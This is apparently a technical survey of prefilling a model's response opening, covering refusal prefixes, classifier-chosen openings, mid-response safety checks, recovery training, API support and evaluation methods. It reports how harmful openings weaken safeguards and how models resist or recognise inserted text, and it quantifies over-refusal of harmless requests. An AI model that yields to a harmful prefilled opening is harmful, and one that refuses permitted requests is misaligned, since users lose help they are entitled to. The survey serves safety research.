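A base model will refuse most harmful requests if its response starts with a suitable phrase, even though nobody has trained it to refuse. The same phrase makes it refuse harmless requests, so a usable system needs a way to choose the opening for each request. "Safety" here means that the model responds well to harmful requests, not that it has the goals its developers intend.

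### Starting the response with a refusal

Qi and colleagues gave two base models the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI and started every response with a short refusal. GPT-4 Turbo scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses.

| Opening | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
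| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Without a prefilled opening, the safety-trained versions of these models gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time. With the best phrase, Llama-2-7B came close to its safety-trained version, and Gemma-7B did at least as well as its safety-trained version.

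Qi and colleagues explain that it is natural in language for a refusal not to be followed by help, and that a model should already learn this pattern in pretraining. They don't explain why some phrases worked better than others, but the mixture account suggests that the weaker phrases can also begin responses that aren't refusals. For example, "I cannot" could continue with "recommend this enough", and "I apologize" with "for the long answer". Adding "fulfill" to "I cannot" rules out most such continuations, and it cut harmful responses by about two-thirds in both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Adding "but I cannot" to "I apologize" cut them by 85% in Llama-2-7B and 93% in Gemma-7B. Length alone doesn't account for the differences, since "I cannot fulfill" worked better than "I am unable", which has the same number of words.

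Some models need an even longer opening. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) let a small aligned model influence the first tokens of a larger model's response. With six guided tokens, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct started to refuse and then gave the harmful answer anyway, so they guided 20 tokens instead.

A response can also count as harmless without being a refusal. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, a judge rated 52.5% of the Llama-3.1-8B base model's responses harmless when the model had no prefilled opening, but only 17.5% contained a standard refusal phrase. Chawla and colleagues attribute the difference to incoherent or repetitive text. The HEx-PHI scores have the same limitation, because they measure how often responses are harmless, not how good the refusals are.

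### What a fixed refusal does to harmless requests

All 330 instructions in that experiment were harmful, so a program that answered "No" to everything would have had a perfect score. A fixed opening is the same for every request, so the model can only treat harmful and harmless requests differently in the text that follows, and a model that has just apologized will rarely go on to help.

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of request on the Olmo-3-7B base model using XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python process. The model answered each prompt eight times, and the WildGuard classifier judged separately whether each response was a refusal and whether it was harmful. The table gives percentages.

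| Opening | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Harmful responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 5.5 | 27.3 |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4 | 89.1 | 0.1 |
| Full stop, blank line, "Okay" | 81.9 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Space, "Okay" | 38.2 | 9.2 | 42.5 |

The apology almost eliminated harmful responses, but it also made the model refuse nearly nine out of ten safe prompts.

Chawla and colleagues found a smaller drawback with the opening "I cannot comply with that request because", which they tried on Llama-3.1-8B. It raised refusals on AdvBench from 17.5% to 97.7%. On two sets of harmless requests that test for unnecessary refusals, the rate rose from 11.0% to 23.7% and from 10.0% to 29.0%. The figures for harmless requests are probably too low, because the scoring apparently left out the opening. It searched for phrases such as "I cannot", which the opening contains, so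 including the opening would have made every rate 100%. A user with a harmless question would still have received a response that began by refusing.

An instruction in the prompt was no alternative for this model. A safety prompt left refusals on AdvBench slightly lower than before, at 15.6%.

### A more selective opening

The "Okay" after a blank line, which Wang and colleagues had chosen for maths, reduced harmful responses on XSTest almost as much as the apology did. The model refused no more safe prompts than it did without a cue. In their examples, the model first considers the request. It plans an explanation for the Python question and describes a violent request as serious and illegal.

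With the cue, the model didn't refuse every unsafe prompt, but WildGuard classified only 1% of the unrefused responses as harmful, compared with 62% without a cue. For safe prompts, 19% of the cued responses reached the 1,024-token limit, so some may have stopped before the model gave its answer.

This result is fragile. The same word after a space instead of a blank line produced more harmful responses than no cue, and those responses were much shorter, at about 140 tokens instead of 600. The benefit also did not appear in two other base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, which refused unsafe prompts less often with "Okay" after a blank line. The cues that worked for maths in those models did not make their refusals more selective either. Like other uses of a maths cue, using one for safety needs a separate test first, with both harmful and harmless requests.

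### Choosing the opening for each request

A classifier can read the request first and choose a refusal opening or an ordinary one. If it chooses wrongly, a harmful response or a needless refusal becomes more likely. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the classifier flags 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. After a refusal opening, the model gives a harmful response to 2% of harmful requests and refuses 90% of harmless ones. After an ordinary opening, it gives a harmful response to 60% of harmful requests and refuses 4% of harmless ones.

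| Policy | Harmful responses (100 harmful requests) | Refusals (9,900 harmless requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the ordinary opening | 60 | 396 |
| Always the refusal opening | 2 | 8,910 |
| The classifier chooses | 8 | 822 |

Choosing an opening for each request is much better than using either opening for all of them. Six of the eight harmful responses come from the ten harmful requests that the classifier missed, so a better refusal phrase would prevent at most two. Improving the ordinary opening would help more. If a more selective cue lowered its rate of harmful responses to harmful requests from 60% to 5%, about two harmful responses would remain in total.

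False alarms matter because harmless requests are so common. The classifier flags 585 requests, 495 of which are harmless. The calculation also assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the model's. In practice, misleading wording in a request may cause both to err, so the true number of harmful responses could be higher.

Real classifiers can raise far more false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous. When Chawla and colleagues used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to screen requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the system refused 99.4% of the AdvBench requests but also 34.5% and 38.0% of the requests in the two harmless sets.

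An earlier method reversed the order and used the refusal to help classify the request. *Prefix Guidance* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) started every response from a chat model with a refusal, then let the model continue for 50 tokens to give its reason. For harmful requests, the reason usually mentioned ethics or the law. For harmless ones, the model invented a reason, such as that the user's list was incomplete. The method then ran a small classifier on the reason to determine whether to keep the refusal. If the refusal was discarded, the model answered again from the original prompt.

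Across five kinds of attack on Vicuna-7B, the average success rate fell from 94.4% to 12.8%. The average quality of responses to ordinary requests fell from 4.04 to 3.87 out of 5. Most of that loss probably comes from refusals that the classifier wrongly kept, since a harmless request gets a fresh answer when it is classified correctly. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, quality did not fall. The method uses an extra 50 tokens even when the request is harmless.

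A small aligned model can choose the opening without a separate classifier, because it tends to refuse harmful requests and start answering others helpfully. *ALIGNBEAM* uses a similar method. At the start of the response, it blends the next-token probabilities of a 3-billion-parameter aligned model with those of the larger model, produces three candidates, and uses another small model to pick the safest. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.4% of AdvBench requests, but also 22.3% and 26.0% of the requests in the two harmless sets, about as many as with the fixed refusal.

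Chawla and colleagues blame the small model's own tendency to refuse too much, but that can't be the whole explanation. When they replaced that model with its base version, which had no alignment training, the refusal rate on the first harmless set rose slightly to 25.4%.

A system can also continue to assess whether a request is harmful after the opening. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) had a small safety-trained model propose tokens for a larger chat model and tracked how many the combined system accepted. When it accepted few, it treated the request as probably harmful and gave the small model more influence. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, this raised unnecessary refusals on XSTest only from 20.0% to 20.8%. The method mixes the two models' probabilities throughout the response, so it isn't pure prefilling.

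### Letting an aligned model reconsider

A model's response is sensitive to its opening, which makes openings useful for steering but also means that a badly chosen one weakens the model's safeguards. One remedy is to give the model another chance to refuse later in the response.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, do this with the assistant header, the special tokens in a chat template that mark where the assistant's turn begins. In safety training, refusals nearly always come directly after this header. Zhang and colleagues found that the header still prompts a refusal when it appears in the middle of a harmful response. Their method works as follows:

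1. The model writes normally for a fixed number of tokens, such as 100.
2. The system makes a temporary copy of the response so far and adds the assistant header to the end.
3. The model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens.
4. If the continuation is a refusal, the system stops the original response and returns the refusal. Otherwise it deletes the copy, and the original response continues.

Unlike a fixed refusal, the header allows the model to either refuse or answer. This version needs no training. A second version applies a linear classifier, or probe, to the model's internal state at the header, without generating any text. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on about 30,000 harmless and harmful conversations.

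The experiments covered models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, plus Claude Sonnet 4 for the version without a probe. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B-it when the response already contained 500 tokens of harmful text. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests.

| Method | Harmful responses stopped | Unnecessary refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified chat model | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
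| Deeper safety training | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Header, model continues | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Header, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

In the last column, the figure for deeper training is the increase over the unmodified model, while the figures for the header methods count only refusals that the checks trigger. Neither header method therefore reduced the 14% of prompts that the chat model already refused.

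How well the version without a probe works depends on how well aligned the model is. It brought Claude Sonnet 4 to over 95% refusals in the same kind of test, but it was less effective on the DeepSeek model. It would probably do little for a base model, which has never learned to refuse after a header. The probe still worked nearly perfectly on DeepSeek, but it needs access to the model's internal states, which many hosted services don't provide. With either version, some harmful text may reach the user before a check stops the response.

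### Training that makes openings matter less

The other remedy is to train the model to recover from a harmful opening by itself. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after a fragment of a harmful answer, up to 100 tokens long. They also included ordinary instructions with the original model's answers, to preserve its usual behaviour.

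After a bad opening of 5 to 40 tokens, the rate of harmful responses fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model's win rate on the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Another training method had a similar effect far into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less probable each token of an unsafe response was under the aligned model than under an unaligned one. Between positions 20 and 100, the typical reduction was a factor of about 8,000 with the new method and about 27 with the baseline (average log differences of 9.0 and 3.3).

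The side effects can be larger than Qi and colleagues found. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng trained the same Llama model this way, its unnecessary refusals on XSTest rose from 20.0% to 29.6%, and its GSM8K score fell from 15.9% to 11.6%. Safety training can increase unnecessary refusals even more in reasoning models. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original.

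Further fine-tuning may also remove the protection. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a deeply aligned Gemma-2-9B on harmless instructions for 50 steps, its refusal rate after 100 tokens of harmful text dropped from 90% to 10%.

A model that has learned to recover from harmful openings might also ignore openings meant to steer it usefully. Recovery training targets harmful text, so an opening that sets a language or format should still work, but these studies didn't test that. Some recent models resist openings that conflict with their usual preferences, even on trivial subjects such as which kind of video game is better. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) started Claude Opus 4.5's answers with about 25 words in favour of the option it normally rejects. In 12% of cases, it returned to its usual choice but didn't identify the words as not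 its own when asked. In another 28%, it identified them but still followed them. All eight models tested resisted much more often when the opening opposed their preference than when it agreed.

A base model has had none of this training, so openings should steer it as easily as before. But it also lacks a target model's ability to recover from a bad opening. Suppose the target has deep safety training, and a small source model mistakenly starts a helpful answer to a harmful request. The target would probably stop and refuse after that opening, but the base model would probably continue. A system that relies on prefilling for safety therefore also has to check the base model's output.

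## Supplying the opening through real interfaces

Prefilling works only if the model receives the opening as the unfinished start of its own response. Anyone who runs an open model can ensure this, although a stray marker or space can spoil it. Hosted services give less control. Anthropic used to recommend prefilling but no longer supports it in its newer models.

### Where the opening goes

With a base model, the user adds the opening to the end of the prompt, and the model continues from there. Serving programs usually have separate interfaces for plain text and chat, and a base model normally needs the plain-text one. The chat interface depends on a chat template, which turns a conversation into a single sequence of tokens. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, every chat request fails if the model has no chat template.

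Tuned models need a template, for example when one of them writes the opening. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens like any other language model, but special markers show who is speaking. A typical sequence has a marker that opens the user's turn, then the question, an end marker, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The opening goes directly after that last marker, with nothing after it. The markers can differ even between two models tuned from the same base model, so the template has to come from the exact model in use.

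A common mistake is to send the opening as an ordinary assistant message. Templates usually put an end marker after each message, so the model treats the opening as a complete reply. In a feature request, the GitHub user fonfonya describes a server that closed the message after the first lines of an apology email to a customer, then started a new assistant turn. The model would probably then write a second email instead of finishing the first.

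Hugging Face's Transformers library and the serving programs vLLM and SGLang all have a setting called continue_final_message that leaves the last message open. Transformers and vLLM don't allow it together with add_generation_prompt, which starts a new message. vLLM turns add_generation_prompt on by default, so the user has to turn it off.

Spaces matter because many vocabularies include the space before a word in the word's token. If an opening ends with "I" and a space, the model has to write "cannot" without its usual space, which it has rarely seen in training. Anthropic's 2025 prefilling interface rejected any opening that ended in a space. Spaces at the start can also cause trouble, because tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, handle them differently. Mistral's older tokenizers add a space before each piece of text they encode, but Mistral's newer Tekken tokenizer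 does not. Small differences in spacing can have large effects. The "Okay" cue, for example, made Olmo-3-7B safer after a blank line but not after a space.

The exact tokens are worth printing just before generation starts. The last token should be the end of the opening, and any start-of-text marker should appear only once. Software can easily add a second marker when it applies the template and splits the text into tokens in separate steps, and Hugging Face warns that duplicates reduce performance.

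### When the two models split text differently

Token IDs differ between vocabularies, so a source model from another family has to pass its opening to the base model as text. This causes a problem if the source model stops mid-word.

Suppose the source splits "unable" into "un" and "able", and the user keeps only the tokens up to "un". If the base model's vocabulary has "unable" as a single token, its training text almost never had "un" followed by "able" as separate tokens. The model therefore gives "able" far too little probability after "I am un" and may write "I am unsure", which starts an answer rather than the intended refusal.

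Passing whole words, as in Nudging, prevents this. The source has to write slightly more than the user keeps, because a word is certain to be complete only once the next one starts. The procedure is as follows:

1. Let the source write until it produces a token that starts with a space.
2. Cut the text just before that space.
3. Add the text to the prompt and split the result with the base model's own tokenizer.

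The base model can then start its first token with a space, as it normally would.

This rule doesn't suit languages that don't put spaces between words, such as Chinese. The user could cut after a punctuation mark or use a program that finds word boundaries. A single character can span several tokens, as DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* notes, and part of a character can't be passed between models as text.

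### Reusing the computation

The base model processes the prompt and the opening in one pass. For each token, it stores intermediate results in the key-value cache for later tokens to use. These results depend only on the text up to that token, so they stay valid whatever the model writes next. A user who samples 16 responses after the same prompt and opening needs to process that text only once.

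However, the stored results for a fixed opening can't be reused across different prompts, because the opening comes after the prompt and its results depend on the prompt too. Only the results for text at the very beginning, such as shared instructions or worked examples, can be reused. The source and base models also can't share a cache, because their weights differ.

Methods that switch between models can still reuse earlier computation. In Weak-to-Strong Decoding, the base model processes the whole draft to check its probabilities, so it can keep the results for the opening and delete the rest. In Nudging, the base model only needs to process each inserted word. But if joining the texts changes how the tokenizer splits an earlier word, the model has to recompute everything from that word on. DeepSeek reports how many prompt tokens it found in its cache, so users can check that reuse is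 working.

### Which hosted services accept an unfinished answer

Mistral and DeepSeek documented prefilling in late 2026. Several companies that host open models, including Huawei Cloud and Groq, also document it. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* described it for Qwen models in 2025. In each case, the request ends with an assistant message that contains the opening.

| Service | How the user marks the message as unfinished |
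|---|---|
| Mistral | "prefix" set to true |
| DeepSeek | "prefix" set to true, through a separate beta address |
| Alibaba Cloud | "partial" set to true |
| Huawei Cloud | "prefix" set to true, or the same two settings as in vLLM |
| Groq | No extra setting in its example |
| Anthropic, models before Claude 4.6 | No extra setting |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | Not accepted |

The examples from these services use tuned chat models, but the method needs a base model, so the interfaces are more useful for testing a target model than for running the method. Mistral returns the opening as part of the response, while Anthropic returned only the continuation, so a scoring program has to handle the two differently.

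Mistral's *Prefix Use Cases* recommends combining an opening with written instructions, because an opening alone can produce "noisy and unpredictable answers". For example, a response that began with "Shakespeare:" sometimes turned into a whole dialogue, presumably because play scripts look like that, while one that began with "Assistant Shakespeare:" stayed a single reply.

It is less clear whether the OpenAI and Google APIs can continue an unfinished answer. An unofficial reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message* says that OpenAI does not allow it. A message in the same thread warns that asking the model to "Continue" is unreliable because the response may start over. Google's *Generating content* describes a request to Gemini as the conversation history plus the latest request, which doesn't settle whether Gemini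 would continue an unfinished answer. A user would have to test this on the exact model.

### Anthropic's withdrawal

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called prefilling a "powerful technique". It recommended starting a response with an opening brace to make Claude skip the introduction and write structured data, or with a character's name in brackets to keep Claude in a role.

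According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and later models return an error if the request ends with a partial assistant message. Anthropic's stated reason is that models are now capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that "most use cases of prefill no longer require it". Of the models the guide lists as current in November 2026, only Claude Haiku 4.5 predates the change.

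Anthropic recommends a different replacement for each use:

- For a fixed format, the structured outputs feature makes the response follow a given schema. For classification, a tool with a list of allowed labels also works.
- To skip an introduction, the user can tell the model to answer directly and remove any introduction that still appears.
- To avoid unnecessary refusals, a clear request should be enough.
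- To resume an interrupted response, the user can quote its last words in a new message and ask the model to continue.
- To repeat reminders in long conversations, the user can put them in the user's messages or supply them through tools.

These replacements cover most of what application developers wanted, but they don't let the user choose the first tokens and sample the rest. Quoted text becomes part of the request, and the model still generates its own opening. Complete assistant messages are still allowed earlier in the conversation, so a user can show the model examples of the style they want.

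Some software hides the change. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the Agno framework now adds a user message whenever a conversation for these models ends with an assistant message. The request succeeds, but the opening becomes a finished turn, so an experiment could run to the end without any prefilling. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* describes a common setting for several providers and still lists Anthropic as supported, which can only be true of the older models.

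### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write their reasoning in a separate block before the answer, so their first tokens belong to the reasoning. If the user puts the opening in the answer, the Transformers library closes the reasoning block before generation starts, and the model answers without reasoning.

The user could instead let the model finish its reasoning block, stop it there and add the opening. By then, the model has usually settled on an approach and often on the answer. The opening can still change how the answer is presented, but it may contradict the model's reasoning.

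An opening meant to influence those decisions belongs at the start of the reasoning. Transformers lets the user name the reasoning field as the one to continue, which keeps the reasoning block open. Base models don't have this problem because they write their reasoning and answer as one text, so an "Okay" at the start comes before both.

DeepSeek's hosted service turns reasoning on by default, but the user can switch it off. A beta field accepts reasoning text for the last assistant message. The documentation doesn't specify whether the model continues that text or treats it as complete, so this needs testing.

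Anthropic never offered prefilling together with its extended thinking mode, and its newest models limit prefilling further. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that users can no longer turn thinking off in that model. *Preserved thinking* tells users to send assistant turns back exactly as they received them, because each block of reasoning is valid only if the conversation before it is unchanged. Users have no obvious way to write the start of the reasoning. OpenAI can return encrypted reasoning for use in later turns, and users cannot sensibly edit that either.

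### Models that recognise inserted text

A tuned model may also resist an opening that the interface accepts. To study prefill awareness, Wang and colleagues used 1,527 either-or questions about everyday preferences. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for one of the options into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. After the model continued, they asked it whether any of its text had come from someone else.

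Four of the eight models recognised inserted text more often than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 never labelled its own text as inserted. It recognised about 35% of the inserted reasoning passages that opposed its usual choice, but only about 9% of the inserted earlier turns. The interface did not accept real reasoning from users, so the researchers wrote the "reasoning" in a block that they opened in the visible answer. With the most helpful prompts, Claude recognised 95% of the reasoning passages, so the 35% rate depended on how the researchers asked as well as on what the model could detect.

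Across all models, kinds of insertion and directions, recognizing the inserted text correlated only weakly with resisting it (0.08). When the text was in Claude's reasoning, Claude returned to its usual choice in about two-thirds of the cases where it identified the text and just under two-fifths of those where it didn't. When the text was at the start of the answer, Claude mostly followed it, even in the cases where it identified it.

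Even the difference for reasoning doesn't show that noticing the insertion caused Claude to change course, because Claude was asked about authorship after it had continued the response. It may have concluded that someone else wrote the first part because the response argued for one option and then picked the other.

When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models identified it much more often, but their resistance hardly changed. Text that opposed the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32, depending on the model.

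The results were less consistent for longer conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of conversations in which earlier assistant turns described seriously harmful actions, but there were no comparable conversations of its own to show how often it would wrongly disown them. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful coding work. Hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to another model's messages also served as a clue, and removing them changed the results. In a separate test of 14 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned replaced text when simply asked to continue.

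A prefilled opening in an unfamiliar style is therefore probably less of a problem than one that commits a tuned model to something it would normally reject. The model may depart from that commitment and return to its usual answer without any sign that it detected the insertion. This can skew comparisons in which a user gives the same opening to the base model and the target model. If the target departs from the opening, the results reflect that tendency as well as its ability, so the user should check how often each model follows the opening.

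## Testing prefilling against prompting, activation steering and training

Prefilling is worth using only if it beats simpler methods that use the same models, and several of the published experiments omit at least one of these comparisons. A user can make the missing comparisons with six runs on the same prompts. Four runs use the base model with either no opening, a well-tuned prompt, a random opening of the same length as the chosen one, or the chosen opening. The other two use the source model alone and the target model.

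### What each run is for

| Compare the chosen opening with | Explanation this can rule out |
|---|---|
| No opening | The base model could already do the task |
| A well-tuned prompt | Clearer instructions would have been enough |
| A random opening | Any text in that position would have helped |
| The source model alone | The source did the work and the base model added nothing |
| The target model | The result still falls well short of fine-tuning |

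All six runs need the same length limit and the same rule for cutting off text after the answer. The four base-model runs also need the same decoding settings, which can matter as much as the method. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested Mistral-7B-v0.2 with greedy decoding and a penalty on repeated tokens. It scored 7.00 out of 10 on the first turn of MT-Bench with three worked examples in the prompt, and 6.61 with none.

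A user who tries 20 openings should also try about 20 prompts, so that both get equal tuning. The random run needs several different openings, because a single random word might work badly, as most did in PreTTY's translation test, and make the chosen opening look better than it is.

Papers leave out the source model's own score more often than any other, but including it can change the conclusion, as it did for Pilot-3B in chat.

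Each run needs four measurements:

- **The wanted behaviour**, scored only on the text after the hand-over point.
- **General ability**, on questions that have nothing to do with the wanted behaviour.
- **Refusals of harmless requests**, including some that sound dangerous.
- **Quality late in long responses.** A judge can grade the last third of each response separately, and the prompts should include some follow-up questions.

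### Why a two-point difference means little

Suppose a judge compares the responses to 500 prompts with reference responses. The chosen opening wins 260 times (52%) and the tuned prompt wins 250 times (50%). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a win rate p over n prompts as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 2.2 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 48% to 56% for the chosen opening.

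If the two methods had answered different prompts, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of 3.2 points. Since they answered the same ones, the user can compare them prompt by prompt, which removes some of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired comparison is usually close to that of a single score. That would make it about 2.2 points here, so the two-point lead is smaller than one standard error.

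A paired standard error of 2.2 points means that the two methods had different results on about 126 of the 500 prompts. The opening won 68 of those and the prompt won 58. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 42% of the time. The same ten-prompt lead would be fairly convincing if the methods had differed on only 20 prompts and split them 15 to 5. It therefore helps to report the number of disagreements as well as the win rates.

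At the usual noise level, a two-point lead becomes statistically significant at about 2,400 prompts. A test needs about 4,900 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size.

Sampling several responses to each prompt can be cheaper than collecting more prompts. On the 164 tasks in HumanEval, Wang estimates that this lowers the smallest significant difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the behaviour being tested. Related prompts, such as one sentence translated in four directions, are not independent tests. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

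The judge adds error that testing more prompts cannot remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in safety and ideology tasks, ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than ones that accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Averaging over several judges and wordings reduces this error.

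Choosing the opening on the test prompts also gives prefilling a false lead over the other methods. If 20 openings were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still beat their average by about three points on 500 prompts by chance. The search for an opening therefore needs prompts that are not in the test set.

A small test will rarely find a significant difference between a prefilled base model and its target, so the lack of one doesn't show that they match. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares a model with itself to see how much difference noise produces, and tests whether two results are equivalent within set bounds. Both checks would help here. A user might decide in advance that three points is close enough, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference is within three points of zero. With 500 prompts and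 one response to each, the interval would usually be too wide to fit.

### URIAL: three examples in the prompt

The first alternative to try is a prompt with examples. URIAL, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts a system prompt and three fixed question-and-answer pairs before the user's question. The system prompt asks for helpful, polite, honest and harmless answers. The example answers address the question in a friendly way, use a numbered list where one fits, and end with a short summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and makes constructive suggestions.

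The prompt is 1,011 tokens long, but a server can cache it because it is the same for every request. The examples also show the base model where an answer ends, which a prefilled opening doesn't.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the responses to 1,000 requests on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| Base model | Plain template | URIAL | Official fine-tuned version |
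|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29, and to 4.97 with eight examples. Lin and colleagues still thought training might be necessary for coding, maths and agents.

URIAL looked weaker in later tests. Zhao and colleagues compared nine base models prompted with URIAL against their fine-tuned versions on MT-Bench, and the fine-tuned version always had the higher average score. Llama-3-70B, for example, scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after fine-tuning. Most of the shortfall came in the second turn, probably because URIAL's examples have only one turn. Adding two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but barely helped Mistral-7B-v0.2.

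Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same high-quality examples they had used in prompts. Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well on the first turn of a conversation, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second. Prefilling may well have a weakness similar to prompting's, since the user has to supply a new opening at every turn.

Another of their experiments suggests that examples help mostly by showing the model what a good answer looks like, which a prefilled opening also does to a small extent. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 on the first turn with no examples, 6.95 with URIAL's three, and 6.83 with only the three answers and no questions. Pairing the answers with the wrong questions lowered the score to 5.69.

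### Proxy tuning: adjusting every token

Proxy tuning changes the base model's prediction at every position. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use two versions of a small model, m₀ from before fine-tuning and m₊ from after it. Every model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Proxy tuning adds the change in the small model's scores to the base model's scores s_B:

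$$\tilde p(y \mid x, h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[s_B(y) + s_{m_+}(y) - s_{m_0}(y)\big]$$

Here h is the response so far. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the result is proportional to B · m₊/m₀, the same product that Li and colleagues' speculative sampling is designed to sample from. If fine-tuning raised the small model's probability of starting with "Here" from 5% to 40% and scaled down the probabilities of all other tokens by the same factor, proxy tuning would raise a base model's probability of "Here" from 10% to 58%.

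This requires the base model's scores for the whole vocabulary at every position, and all three models have to run for every token. The models must also share a vocabulary, although *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes that requirement by combining their predictions byte by byte. Prefilling an opening works without those scores and requires only an interface that lets the base model continue a partial response.

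Neither method can work fully on a service that is too closed. When Liu and colleagues tried proxy tuning on GPT-3.5, the interface showed only the five most probable tokens and could not continue a partial response. They could therefore adjust only single-token answers to multiple-choice questions, which raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

Proxy tuning with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models closed 88% of the gap between Llama-2-70B and its chat version on average, but the results varied widely by task. On grade-school maths, the 70B base model solved 9.6% of the problems, the proxy-tuned model 32.0% and the 70B chat model 51.8%. The small chat model alone solved 23.0%, so combining it with the large model helped. In coding, however, the small tuned model alone usually did at least as well as the proxy-tuned large one.

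Proxy tuning can also impose a format that appears only at the end of a response. Liu and colleagues trained the small model on maths solutions with four hash signs before the final answer, and over 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' responses then used that format. Unlike a prefilled opening, proxy tuning also lets the user adjust its strength, by multiplying the score difference by a number α. On TruthfulQA, raising α made answers more truthful, but raising it above 0.4 made them less informative.

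### Prefix Steering: changing activations briefly

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, called its activation. Activation steering adds a fixed direction to these activations to encourage a behaviour, usually at every token the model generates. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) studies the effect of stopping earlier with Prefix Steering, which changes activations only at the last token of the prompt or over a short span that starts there.

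They prove that, under certain conditions, changing one activation has exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. An attention head is a component that combines information from earlier tokens. Token j gets a weight aⱼ and contributes a value vⱼ, and the head's output is the weighted average:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

An added token p adds one term to each sum. To get the same output without p, steering must change the weight of the prompt's last token, n, to aₙ + aₚ and its value to the weighted average of vₙ and vₚ. For example, if aₙ is 3 and aₚ is 1, the new weight is 4 and the new value is three-quarters vₙ plus one-quarter vₚ.

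Moving the activation of n a quarter of the way towards that of p gives the right value but generally not the right weight. The condition is that some direction z changes the weight without changing the value:

$$W_V z = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad (W_Q h)^\top W_K z \ne 0$$

W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that produce the head's queries, keys and values. Here h is the activation of the token that attends to the others. If such a direction exists, adding the right amount of z corrects the weight.

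The proof treats one attention head and holds the other activations fixed. The match can become inexact as the reading token changes, and a longer prompt is harder to imitate. With several heads, an exact match may not exist. The experiments also used simpler directions, which only partly agreed with those constructed from the theory. Each was the average activation on examples with the wanted behaviour minus the average on examples without it. The theorem makes it plausible that a brief change can act like a prompt, but how well this works has to be measured in experiments.

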